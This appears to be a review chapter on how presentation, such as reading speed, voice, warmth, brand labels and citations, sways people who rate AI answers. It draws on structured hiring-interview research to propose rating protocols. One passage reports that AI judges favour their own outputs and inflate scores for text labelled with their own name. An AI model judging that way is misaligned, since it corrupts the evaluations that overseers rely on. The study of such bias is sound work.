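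Delivery affected how people rated the text's quality. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated it 0.96 at 600 words a minute, 0.89 at 160 and 0.82 at 6,000. Text that appeared backwards or in random order scored 0.67 and 0.61. Delivery accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, but it should have accounted for none. Some participants also described differences in depth or detail that could only have come from the speed or from chance. One wrote that slow text gave "an illusion that the computer is using more power", which suggested an accurate answer.

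People trusted the tool less when the text appeared backwards or in random order. The three normal speeds led to different quality ratings, but no clear difference in trust, liking or willingness to use the tool. The researchers did not ask anyone to find errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a comfortable reading speed makes errors harder to notice. If an arena displays each answer at its model's own speed, that speed may still slightly affect the votes.

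### Warmth and claimed identity

A persona is the character that a developer gives an AI system through its name, its tone and the way it describes itself. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) provides the best evidence on warmth because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Each person saw three correct and three incorrect chatbot answers, with the incorrect ones assigned to questions at random. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

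Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than with the neutral one, so warmth raised the false positive rate in a task much like checking an AI's answer for accuracy. Warmth in text depends partly on wording, so this experiment isolated delivery less cleanly than one that plays the same words in two voices. It also covered only six trivia questions. The correct answer to one, about forest area per person, changed after the experiment, so gold labels can go out of date even for simple facts.

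Access to sources did not solve the problem. Some participants checked every answer, wrongly assuming the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never checked. Their existing attitudes to chatbots explained how much they checked better than any feature of the answers did. People who consulted another AI were more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search were not. However, participants chose their own sources, so the AI users may have been better at the task already.

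Earlier research on persona is less consistent. Yazan and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse, and another in which warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot. They also cite evidence that people are more forgiving of a chatbot's errors when its design is more human-like. A forgiving rater might spot the mistake about honey but call it minor. A human-like design does not always increase trust. Dubiel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trusted a virtual character more with an older synthetic voice than with a realistic neural one.

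A name or job title could also matter because it suggests where the advice comes from. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite research in which people who took advice into account gave it similar weight whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from other people. That is mild evidence against a strong effect of human identity, but it doesn't cover claims of expertise. If answer A began "As a paediatrician", a rater might check it less carefully. Because the claim would be false, it should lower the answer's score for honesty, but not its score for whether the advice about honey is correct. A developer could measure the claim's influence by deleting those three words for half the raters.

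Most of these experiments did not measure whether people recognised correct answers:

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What they measured | Answers known to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkland and colleagues | "Uh", speed and pitch | How confident the speech sounded | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Speed and order of text | Liking, trust and perceived quality | No |
| Dubiel and colleagues | Older or newer voice | Liking of the voice and choice of meal | No |
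| Leschanowsky and colleagues | Speech or text, and speed of key words | Perceptions and permission decisions | No |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Human-like or machine-like voice | Liking, trust and changes of diagnosis | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tone of voice | Trust and choice of answer or product | Yes, in question-answering |
| Yazan and colleagues | Warm or neutral chatbot | Agreement with answers and accuracy | Yes |

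In both experiments that used answers known to be wrong, people accepted more of those answers when they were delivered in certain ways. Two experiments, one with 36 people, aren't enough to show how large the effect would be among trained raters.

### Rating spoken answers

Raters should not rely on a confident voice any more than on confident wording, since a developer can add or remove an "uh" by changing a setting. Raters can also judge a voice too harshly. The Mandarin results suggest that some people will trust a synthetic voice less if it gives the correct warning about honey in an urgent tone. A developer who looked only for wrong answers that raters had accepted would miss this error.

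In the symptom-checker experiment, agreement with their own view made people much surer, and they then spent less than half as long on their final choice. A rater who already believes that babies can have honey with their first solid food will take answer A as confirmation, largely regardless of how it sounds. Raters should therefore take extra care with answers that match what they already think.

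When a rater compares two spoken answers of similar quality, they may favor the one with the more pleasant voice without noticing. The developer can avoid this by using the same voice for both answers, or by supplying transcripts if the sound is not being judged. A rater who has only the audio can write down the main claim and look it up before giving a score.

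## What structure did for hiring interviews

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, follows up on whatever seems interesting and forms an overall view of the candidate. A structured interview uses preset questions and scoring rules. Researchers still dispute how much better structured interviews predict job performance, and even good structured interviews reward a candidate's manner to some extent.

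### The fifteen components

In 1997, Campion, Palmer and Campion drew up the most comprehensive list of what makes an interview structured. They counted as structure anything meant to make an interview more reliable or valid, by standardising it or by helping the interviewer decide what to ask and how to judge the answers. Seven of their fifteen components concern what the interviewer asks, and eight concern how the answers are scored.

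In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) checked this grouping by asking 30 experts how well each component fitted each group. The experts agreed with the original placement of fourteen components. They leaned towards counting the remaining one, control of ancillary information such as a CV or test scores, as part of scoring.

The researchers also counted how often each component appeared in 104 interviews described in articles and book chapters from 1997 to 2010. The table lists the share of interviews that used each component, beside that component's nearest counterpart in rating AI outputs.

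| Group | Component | Share of interviews | Nearest counterpart in rating AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Base questions on an analysis of the job | 71% | Choose prompts and criteria from what users need |
| Asking | Ask every candidate the same questions | 74% | Give every model the same prompts |
| Asking | Limit prompting and follow-up | 27% | Script the user's later turns in a conversation; none for single answers |
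| Asking | Use better types of question | 78% | Use prompts that separate good answers from poor ones |
| Asking | Hold longer interviews or ask more questions | 19% | Test each model on more prompts |
| Asking | Control ancillary information | 17% | Hide the model's name and maker |
| Asking | Take no questions from the candidate until afterwards | 6% | None |
| Scoring | Rate each answer or use several scales | 71% | Score each criterion separately |
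| Scoring | Use anchored rating scales | 66% | Describe or show what earns each score |
| Scoring | Take notes | 19% | Have raters record the evidence for a score |
| Scoring | Use several interviewers | 45% | Use several raters for each output |
| Scoring | Use the same interviewers for all candidates | 13% | Have the same raters judge every model |
| Scoring | Don't discuss candidates between interviews | 4% | Keep raters from seeing each other's scores |
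| Scoring | Train interviewers | 52% | Train raters on outputs with gold labels |
| Scoring | Combine scores statistically | 11% | Use mechanical combination, a fixed rule for merging scores |

The "better" questions usually ask what a candidate did in a past situation, such as dealing with an angry client, or what they would do in an imagined one. Both kinds give the interviewer something specific to score.

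The average interview had about six of the fifteen components. Research on structured interviews is therefore mostly about planned questions, separate ratings, anchored scales and trained interviewers. There is much less evidence about rarer components, such as keeping interviewers from discussing candidates. Some researchers may have used components they did not describe, so the components could be more common than reported.

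Working interviewers may think of structure in fewer than fifteen components. Chapman and Zweig (2005), in *Developing a Nomological Network for Interview Structure*, surveyed 812 interviewees and 592 interviewers and found that four dimensions described structure best: consistent questions, sophisticated questions, standardised evaluation and rapport building. The 1997 list does not include rapport building, which is the small talk before the interview begins.

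Arenas already have much of the first group, including shared prompts and hidden model names, but very little of the second. Voters don't apply separate criteria or anchors, and they don't record the evidence.

### How well interviews predict performance

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined the results of two earlier meta-analyses in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. They estimated that interview scores correlate with job performance at .42 when the interview is structured and .19 when it is not. Structured interviews had the highest average correlation of any selection method they reviewed, just ahead of job knowledge tests (.40) and well ahead of cognitive ability tests (.31).

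These correlations are easier to understand with an example. If a company hired two applicants at random, the one who scored higher in a structured interview would be the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with about 56% for an unstructured interview and 50% for a coin toss. These figures assume that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

Structured interviews also vary widely around that average. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues advised employers to think of the figure as .42 plus or minus .24, a range meant to cover the middle 80% of cases. At the bottom of that range, .18, a structured interview predicts no better than the average unstructured one. At the top, .66, an employer using the interview would pick the better of two workers about 73% of the time.

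The researchers usually measured performance by supervisors' ratings, which are a weaker standard than a paediatric guideline on honey. Supervisors disagree with each other, which lowers the correlation between interview scores and ratings. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Reliability is typically about .60, so the correction raises the correlation by about 29%. The correction removes only the effect of random disagreement, so if charming employees also charm their supervisors, an interview that rewards charm will still look more valid than it is.

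### The dispute over range restriction

Suppose a company scores applicants from 1 to 10 and hires only those who score 8 or more. A researcher can measure job performance only for the people hired, whose interview scores hardly differ. The scores will seem to predict performance poorly, even if applicants who scored 3 would have done the job badly. Researchers correct for this problem, called range restriction, by estimating how much more widely scores varied among all the applicants.

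Researchers often lack the data to correct for the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired. In a 1994 meta-analysis of interviews by McDaniel and colleagues, only 14 of 245 studies supplied the necessary figures. In those studies, the standard deviation of scores among people hired averaged 68% of that among all applicants. McDaniel and colleagues applied a correction based on this average to every study.

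Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. The 68% must have come from studies that interviewed applicants and followed those hired. Most studies of selection methods instead test current employees, whom the company hired in some other way. Their interview scores vary less than applicants' scores only to the extent that the old method favoured people who also do well in the new interview. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations much above .50 between different selection methods. At a correlation of .50, if a company hired three in ten applicants, the spread of its employees' interview scores would be about 90% of the applicants' spread, so the right correction would be small. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they lacked the data for a sound one.

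Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2013), in *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making*, reanalysed the 1994 data and reached a very different conclusion. They started from the fact that companies rarely hire on interview scores alone. When a company hires on something else, it can't select people for the random errors in their interview scores, so range restriction reduces the real differences between people but leaves the errors as large as before.

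The consequence is easiest to see with variance, the square of the spread. If people hired have 68% of the applicants' spread, they have 46% of the variance:

- In unstructured interviews, errors made up an estimated 29% of the variance among applicants and real differences 71%. After hiring, the errors still contribute 29 points of the remaining 46, which leaves 17 of the original 71 for real differences. Their spread has therefore fallen to 49% of what it was.
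- In structured interviews, errors made up only 16%. The same calculation leaves 30 of the original 84 points for real differences, and their spread falls to 60%.

The less reliable interview therefore gets the larger correction. This raised the estimates for both kinds to .56, and the advantage of structure disappeared.

Oh and colleagues then adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to stay unpublished. The pattern of results suggested that 19 low correlations were missing for structured interviews and none for unstructured ones. Filling in the missing results lowered the structured estimate to .45.

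| Data and corrections | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 data, no corrections | .27 | .19 |
| 1994 data, older correction for range restriction | .47 | .34 |
| 1994 data, correction by Oh and colleagues | .56 | .56 |
| The same, also adjusted for publication bias | .45 | .56 |
| 2014 data, no corrections | .36 | .13 |
| Part of the 1994 data with the 2014 data, corrections by Sackett and colleagues | .42 | .19 |

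The two groups agree that most range restriction in this research is indirect, meaning that companies hired on something other than the interview score alone. But the correction by Oh and colleagues depends on the 68% figure holding across the whole data set, and indirect restriction is rarely that severe. Sackett and colleagues calculate that a measure with a reliability of .70 would keep at least 70% of its spread even if the company had hired one applicant in a hundred by a method that correlated .90 with the measure. They accept that indirect restriction can matter when that correlation exceeds .70 and the company hires at most one applicant in ten, but they consider this combination implausible for the average study.

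Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch (2014), in *Moving Forward Indirectly*, also corrected for indirect restriction. Using mostly different studies, they estimated correlations of .20, .46 and .71 at three increasing levels of structure. Sackett and colleagues think these corrections are too large as well, but the results show that correcting for indirect restriction does not necessarily remove the advantage of structure.

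Publication bias is the better argument against a large advantage for structured interviews. If the 19 missing results are real, the uncorrected averages in the 1994 data become .20 and .19, which are nearly equal. Oh and colleagues present this adjustment as a test of how sensitive the estimate is, because nobody can check whether the missing studies exist. The pattern could also have arisen if researchers ran small structured interviews more carefully than large ones. Sackett and colleagues did not adjust for missing studies when they derived .42. Structured interviews predicted performance better in the uncorrected results of both data sets, so they probably have an advantage, but perhaps a smaller one than .42 against .19 suggests.

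### Why some structured interviews work better than others

A company can call an interview structured and still leave out most of the components. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews* (2023), suspect that this is part of the reason the validity of structured interviews varies so widely. For example, some employers rate each answer on an anchored scale, while others wait until the end to rate or use a generic scale. Interviewers also don't always follow the format they are given.

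The wording of questions may matter too. If an interviewer asks about "an occasion" when a candidate dealt with an angry client, one candidate may describe a typical day and another their greatest success. The interviewer then scores two different things on the same scale. Huffcutt and Murphy recommend asking for an occasion when the candidate was particularly effective, if that is what the employer wants to know.

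They also think careful rating scales do not remove the effect of speaking ability. In their example, a brilliant but distant tax accountant loses the job to a livelier candidate who knows less about tax. Liveliness would be a fair reason to hire someone for a sales job. A developer faces a similar choice about warmth, which may belong in a score for a companion chatbot's conversation but not in a score for medical accuracy.

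Some of the advantage of structured interviews may come from which qualities they assess rather than how they are scored. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001) found in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews* that structured interviews tend to focus on qualities more closely related to job performance, which accounts for at least part of their higher validity. A developer who copied the scales and training but had raters score the wrong qualities would lose that part of the benefit.

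### How much candidates' self-presentation still counts

An interview could predict performance better because it asks better questions, even if candidates' charm still sways the interviewers as much as before. Better prediction therefore doesn't show that an interview resists presentation effects.

Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, tested resistance more directly with a meta-analysis of how candidates' self-presentation relates to their ratings. Levashina and colleagues report its results for verbal impression management, such as claiming credit for achievements or agreeing with the interviewer, and for nonverbal behaviour, such as smiling and eye contact:

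| Self-presentation | Correlation with ratings, low structure | Correlation with ratings, high structure |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .27 | .17 |
| Nonverbal | .40 | .30 |

The two correlations fell by about a third and a quarter respectively. Of two candidates, the one with the more engaging nonverbal behaviour would get the higher rating about 63% of the time with little structure and 60% with a lot, which is a small improvement for any particular pair.

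These correlations don't isolate the effect of presentation, because capable people may also present themselves well. They also come from different interviews, and employers who use more structure may differ in other ways, such as having more experienced interviewers. Structure could also lower the correlation without making interviewers less susceptible to charm. If better questions bring out larger differences in competence, charm explains a smaller share of the variation in ratings, even though it adds as many points as before.

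Later job performance partly shows whether self-presentation reflects competence. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, report that in the 2009 meta-analysis, impression management correlated .47 with interview ratings but only .15 with job performance ratings. Interviewers therefore seem to give these tactics too much credit. However, in a review of the interview as a social situation, Melchers, Ingold and colleagues describe the evidence on whether self-presentation harms validity as limited.

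In their own meta-analysis of interviews with at least some structure, Levashina and colleagues found that self-promotion had the strongest link with ratings (.26), followed by nonverbal tactics (.18), tactics aimed at pleasing the interviewer (.13) and defensive tactics such as apologies (.12). Self-promotion may still affect ratings in structured interviews because it looks like an answer to the question. An interviewer who asks about past achievements can hardly ignore the ones a candidate describes, and has no quick way to check them. Similarly, an AI answer that begins by claiming to follow official medical guidance could get a higher accuracy rating, even on an anchored scale, unless the rater looks up the guidance.

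Candidates also adapt to the questions. In four studies with 467 people, they promoted themselves more when interviewers asked about past behaviour than when they asked about imagined situations. Fewer candidates used impression management in structured interviews for promotions, probably because an employer can check what its own staff claim to have done. Raters of AI outputs can also check many of the claims they read.

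Paid raters may have another advantage over interviewers. Peck and Levashina found that impression management affected ratings more when the rater was the person the candidate was trying to impress than when the rater was an observer. Paid raters are usually closer to observers than arena voters are.

Kutcher and Bragger's 2004 research on bias against overweight applicants suggests which components of structure matter. According to Levashina and colleagues, structured questions alone reduced the bias, and combining them with structured scoring removed it. This is only indirect evidence about presentation, because body weight is not a way of delivering an answer. But an interviewer sees weight immediately and should ignore it, as a rater should ignore a bold heading when judging accuracy. Developers who give every model the same prompts are already close to having structured questions, but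 they have yet to add structured scoring, which removed the remaining bias in interviews.

Research on race and gender also hints that the timing of ratings matters. Levashina and colleagues found that minority and female candidates were rated 0.20 standard deviations lower in structured interviews studied before 1996, but there was almost no difference in later research. The later interviews did not have significantly more components, but fewer left all the rating until the end. However, the analysis covers only 21 studies, and attitudes and hiring practices also changed over those years.

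A more recent meta-analysis, *Speaking without words* (Martín‐Raugh, Kell and colleagues, 2023), is less favourable to structure. It combined 63 studies with 4,868 participants and found that nonverbal cues were strongly related to interview ratings, with correlations of .62 for professional appearance, .45 for eye contact and .43 for head movement. The interview's structure, length and medium had little effect on these relationships.

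Professional appearance correlates more strongly with interviewers' ratings than structured interview scores correlate with job performance (.42). The two figures come from different studies, and candidates who dress well may also have prepared well. But an interviewer's rating may depend more on clothes than on anything that will matter at work.

The finding about structure conflicts with the drop from .40 to .30 in the 2009 meta-analysis. The studies averaged only 77 people each, and dividing them by both cue and level of structure leaves small groups, so the researchers could have missed a drop of that size. The two teams may also have counted different behaviours and defined structure differently. Structure probably still reduces presentation effects without eliminating them, but the evidence for this is weaker for nonverbal cues than the 2009 figures alone suggest. Developers would be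 safer removing irrelevant cues where possible than relying on scoring rules to make raters ignore them.

### First impressions

Interviewers begin to judge a candidate before they ask the first planned question. Brian Swider and his co-authors published a meta-analysis in August 2026 that combined 204 samples from 145 studies of first impressions at work. According to the University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions after forming in less than a minute*, people based these impressions more on how someone communicated and looked than on content, such as spoken answers or a résumé. People also tended to form one overall impression instead of judging competence and warmth separately, which resembles the halo effect. The impressions were still related to how people saw each other weeks later.

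This may understate how much content would matter to a rater, because the first minute of a meeting offers little content to judge, while a written AI answer is usually there in full. The meta-analysis also can't show that first impressions caused later decisions. Swider recommends structured evaluations and several decision-makers to limit the influence of first impressions, but he doesn't present this as a finding of the meta-analysis.

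First impressions can affect structured interviews too. In *Initial evaluations in the interview*, Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) studied internship interviews that began with small talk. Interviewers' early impressions correlated .42 with their final ratings and .22 with internship offers.

Some of those impressions may have been accurate. Candidates who seemed competent during the small talk also got higher ratings from a separate interviewer, and from another who had skipped the small talk. In each case, early impressions of competence explained about five percentage points of the variation in ratings beyond what liking and similarity explained. How much the first interviewer liked a candidate, or felt similar to them, did not significantly predict the other interviewers' ratings.

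In the equation for a rating, liking therefore looks like part of the rater's own error, which averaging can reduce. Impressions of competence are harder to classify. The researchers plausibly suggest that they reflect real ability, but a confident-seeming candidate could impress every interviewer without being any better at the job. The study compared interviewers' judgements with each other and with job offers, not with later performance, so it can't show whether these impressions are useful information or a shared bias.

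Levashina and colleagues suggest banning small talk, scripting it or at least limiting its length, although they found little research on whether this makes interviews more valid. Chatbots make small talk too, such as praising the user's question. A developer who wants raters to score accuracy can delete this small talk before they see the answer.

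## Deciding what to rate and what raters should see

A developer has to know what the ratings are for before deleting praise or anything else from an answer. Praise has no bearing on whether honey is safe for a baby, but it may matter to someone practising a language with a chatbot. A protocol therefore defines the task first, then what raters see and what help they get.

### Step one: turn the task into a few criteria

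Employers begin with a job analysis, a study of what the work involves and what someone needs to do it well. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, says the analysis must also define the outcome the interview should predict. It recommends checking scores against that outcome as well as recruiters' opinions. For answers to parents' medical questions, the outcome might be that a child stays safe when the parent follows the advice.

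One way to find criteria is to collect critical incidents, which the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) describes as examples of notably good or bad performance. A paediatrician who had read many chatbot answers might remember one that allowed babies honey at too young an age, one that gave the right age but didn't advise a parent whose baby had already eaten some, and one that put a correct warning after six paragraphs on nutrition. These incidents suggest accuracy, completeness and clarity as criteria.

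A list of qualities to rate soon grows too long to use. According to OPM's *structured interview*, each of the agency's interviews covers five to eight competencies. OPM suggests shortening a list by measuring some competencies in another way, or by asking experts which ones distinguish successful performers or are lacking among current staff. An AI developer could similarly let software check that links work, and drop spelling from the list if every model spells well.

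For *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of AI second opinions, physicians also settled on eight criteria for the quality of a response, including factual grounding, use of the patient's data, management and safety. They added a rule that if a diagnosis, conclusion or treatment plan was based on a false fact, that part could score no higher than 1. Under such a rule, thoroughness could not make up for answer A's mistake about honey.

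Raters also need to be able to observe whatever they score. The committee behind *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) included seven senior clinicians, and two technical specialists whose job was to make sure that the indicators were measurable. "Trustworthy" would be a poor criterion because it invites raters to report an impression, whereas "agrees with a current guideline" tells them what to look up. For the honey question, five criteria might be enough:

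| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Medical claims agree with a current guideline | No | Yes |
| Safety | A parent could follow the advice exactly without endangering the baby | No | Yes |
| Completeness | The answer gives the age limit, the reason and what to do if the baby has already eaten honey | No | Partly |
| Stated certainty | The wording is as sure as the evidence allows | Too sure | Not sure enough |
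| Communication | A parent could find and understand the main advice in one reading | Yes | Yes, though it is clumsy |

The completeness criterion applies only to this question, and writing such criteria for every prompt takes work. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) suggests that the work can be worthwhile. When an AI judge assessed the safety of 236 responses, its verdicts matched human gold labels 95.3% of the time with criteria written for each prompt and 87.3% with a general safety instruction, or about 11 mistakes instead of 30. Human raters may benefit less, since experienced ones already know some of the information that specific criteria give a model. A developer with thousands of prompts could write criteria for each type of question and reserve prompt-specific ones for high-risk cases.

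### Step two: decide whether presentation counts

There is a good case for treating presentation as part of quality. A worried parent asking a chatbot for advice has to find the advice in the answer and understand it, and may stop asking questions if the chatbot is rude. Users' preferences also matter because the product is for them. A developer who dismisses their preference for warm answers as bias may just be imposing the developer's own taste.

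*PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI health assistants, rates conversational quality on a separate scale. An assistant gets the lowest score if it is so wordy that it obscures key information, or if it openly judges the patient's choices. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, a committee excluded indicators unrelated to direct clinical decisions, so warmth would probably go unscored. Both choices are defensible, because conversational quality matters less in a tool that drafts treatment plans for doctors than in one that talks to patients.

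Employers face the same choice. Liveliness, for example, is relevant to a sales job but not to a tax accountant's. Levashina and colleagues note that restaurant servers and casino staff have only a short time to seem competent, likeable and caring, so an employer may want to score their impression management, though doing so would be undesirable in an engineer's interview. They also distinguish candidates who describe their real skills attractively from those who invent skills, and treat only the invention as a bias. A response that falsely claims to follow official guidance is like a candidate who invents skills, which isn't relevant to any job. A bold heading that leads a parent to correct advice is more like an attractive description of real skills.

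A developer can keep presentation out of the accuracy score by having raters score it on a separate scale. A rater who likes an answer's warmth can then record that there, and the developer, rather than each rater, decides how much warmth should count.

Rating qualities separately can reveal differences that one overall score would hide. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs* (2026), experts gave a model's answers an average of 4.05 out of 5 for patient communication, 3.84 for clinical correctness and 3.52 for safety. Separate scales do not rule out a halo effect, however, so pleasant wording may still have raised the safety score.

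The presentation scale should also be narrow. *PatientAgentBench* counts informativeness as part of conversational quality, so an answer that leaves out important facts could lose points both there and for completeness. The table gives certainty its own row because wording such as "I think" or "definitely" is partly a matter of style but also indicates how strong the evidence is.

### Step three: control what raters see

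Hiding the model's name from raters takes almost no effort, and experiments with labels show why it can matter. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people chose between human and AI versions of a text. They chose the AI version 51% to 55% of the time, depending on the task, when the texts were unlabeled. With labels, they tended to prefer whichever text was marked "Human Generated", even when the label was false.

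A label can also make people overlook errors. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that a logical fallacy lowered people's ratings of a comment by 1.47 points when the comment had no label, 1.28 when it was labelled as AI-written and only 0.42 when it was labelled as human-written. Comments without a fallacy scored about the same under every label, so the human label made people more forgiving of bad reasoning rather than more generous in general.

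The effect does not always appear. In *Know Your Author* (2026), short stories labelled as human-written averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI-written 4.52 and unlabelled ones 4.37, differences small enough to be due to chance. People may also care less about who wrote a story they enjoy than about who made an argument.

Raters of AI outputs usually know that a machine wrote everything, so brand names are a greater concern than labels saying whether a human or an AI wrote the text. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) tested brand labels with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges. Scores for informativeness rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when an output was falsely labelled with the judge's own name. Human raters can't favour their own brand in this way, but they may favour a particular chatbot. Their bias may also be smaller, since *The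 human-authorship halo* (2025) found that labels saying who had written a literary passage swayed AI evaluators about two and a half times as much as people.

Raters may be able to tell which AI wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured their own answers to medical questions without seeing any names. Showing the names reduced this self-preference by about 8%. The judges were probably responding to familiar style or formatting, and a person who uses one chatbot every day might recognise it in the same way.

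Showing answer A first to half the raters and second to the other half adds no work, and it stops a preference for the first answer from favouring one model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) swapped the order of arguments for this reason in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They also had the two sides argue simultaneously, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. Having each rater judge both orders would show which raters have a position bias, but it doubles the work, and raters may remember their first verdict.

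The number of answers a rater sees at once should depend on how the ratings will be used. Ranking answers requires comparing them, but a safety check can be done on a single answer. Showing answers one at a time keeps raters from simply picking the longer one, but it also makes small differences in quality harder to notice.

A transcript removes pitch, pace and accent from a spoken answer. The nearest parallel in hiring is the telephone interview, which removes gestures and facial expressions but keeps the voice. Levashina and colleagues propose that phone and video interviews would gain more from structure than face-to-face ones, but they found little research on either format. The case for transcripts therefore depends mostly on the experiments in which voice changed people's choices.

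Reading affects judgments too, since people in the experiments on permission requests agreed more readily to text than to speech. Transcripts also lose information. A voice assistant might pronounce a drug's name so badly that a patient hears a different one, but the transcript would show the correct name. A developer can have one group score accuracy from transcripts and another listen to the audio and score clarity and tone. This requires more raters and someone to check the transcripts for errors.

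**Neutral rewriting.** A developer can go further and have a model rewrite every answer in the same plain style. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) includes instructions like this for hiding whether a person or an AI wrote a sentence of peer review. They ban the first person, formal openers, emphatic adjectives and modal hedges (words such as "may" and "might"), and set a target of 12 to 25 words per sentence. A stricter version also bans recommendations, so advice to add an experiment becomes a statement that the experiment is absent.

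These rules would damage medical answers. "Honey may contain botulism spores" would become "Honey contains botulism spores", which is false for most jars. "Do not give honey before the first birthday" would lose its instruction. Answer B would lose its "I think", so raters could no longer judge whether it was suitably certain. A capable model might also correct answer A's mistake while rewriting it, and raters would then approve a different answer from the one parents receive.

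Rewriting a text can also affect how readers judge it. Readers found the texts about sweeteners more credible after AI agents had rewritten them. A developer who rewrites answers should at least check them as *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) does, by having people score how well the rewrite preserved the content separately from how well it changed the style. This check adds a second rating task.

Lighter edits, such as deleting praise, are safer than full rewriting. Software can also strip bold type and headings without changing the words. Full rewriting is better suited to a small experiment in which raters score both the original and rewritten answers and the developer investigates any large differences. Differences in length are harder to remove because cutting an answer also cuts its content, so a developer may prefer to adjust for length statistically after the ratings are collected.

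### Step four: give raters the means to check

Giving raters more time might help, though the evidence from hiring research is only suggestive. In a study of 151 applicants at 25 firms, self-promotion had no significant effect on the outcome when interviews were longer (Tsai, Chen and Chiu, 2005, as reported by Levashina and colleagues). But a longer interview gives the interviewer more evidence to weigh against the candidate's claims, while a rater who spends longer on the same answer gets no new evidence unless they look for it.

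Even then, they may find only what they expect. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was right most of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. In the end, they answered 74% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%.

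Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and scored 73% overall. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen it, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that working alone is better, but the results suggest an inexpensive test. Half the raters would look up the age limit for honey before reading answers A and B, and the other half would look it up afterwards.

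A developer should choose reference material for raters independently of the answer being rated, because citations can be a form of presentation. *Search Arena* (2025) found that users preferred answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were almost as strongly related to their preferences (coefficient of 0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Users who did not check the citations apparently took them as a sign that the answer was well researched.

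Researchers were less swayed by the number of citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices between answers to scientific questions, made by researchers with access to the cited sources. After accounting for length and content, more citations slightly lowered an answer's chance of being chosen, while more varied sources slightly raised it. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, annotators with PhD-level training penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. *SciArena* (2025), which collected the larger set, also found that its users preferred citations that supported the claim. Because these raters had both expertise and access to the sources, the results don't show whether access alone would be enough for ordinary raters.

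*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI fact-check help raters. The AI assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. Separate groups of crowd workers saw different parts of this output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure and its verdicts were right 60.5% of the time.

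Unaided raters got 69.3% right. Those who saw search results and quoted evidence got 73.3% right, and this was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict got 86% right when the assistant was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Raters had read several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, so warnings are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

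The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made raters less accurate. Some of the rise may be due to weaker raters dropping out. Even so, a developer should keep testing an assistant after raters have gained experience.

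The assistant alone scored 87.7% on the full set, so people improved accuracy most where it was unsure. Accuracy was 89.3% when unaided raters judged the 280 sentences and the assistant judged the rest. It was 91.3% when the raters saw quoted evidence, although practice may explain part of that gain too. Jain and colleagues also chose the dividing line using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may inflate both results.

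An AI assistant can suggest what raters should look up. Recchia and colleagues gave half their freelancers a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so better questions might improve accuracy.

**Arguments for both sides.** In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Carro and colleagues tested this method on little-known scientific developments, choosing topics and participants so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which might be defending either answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

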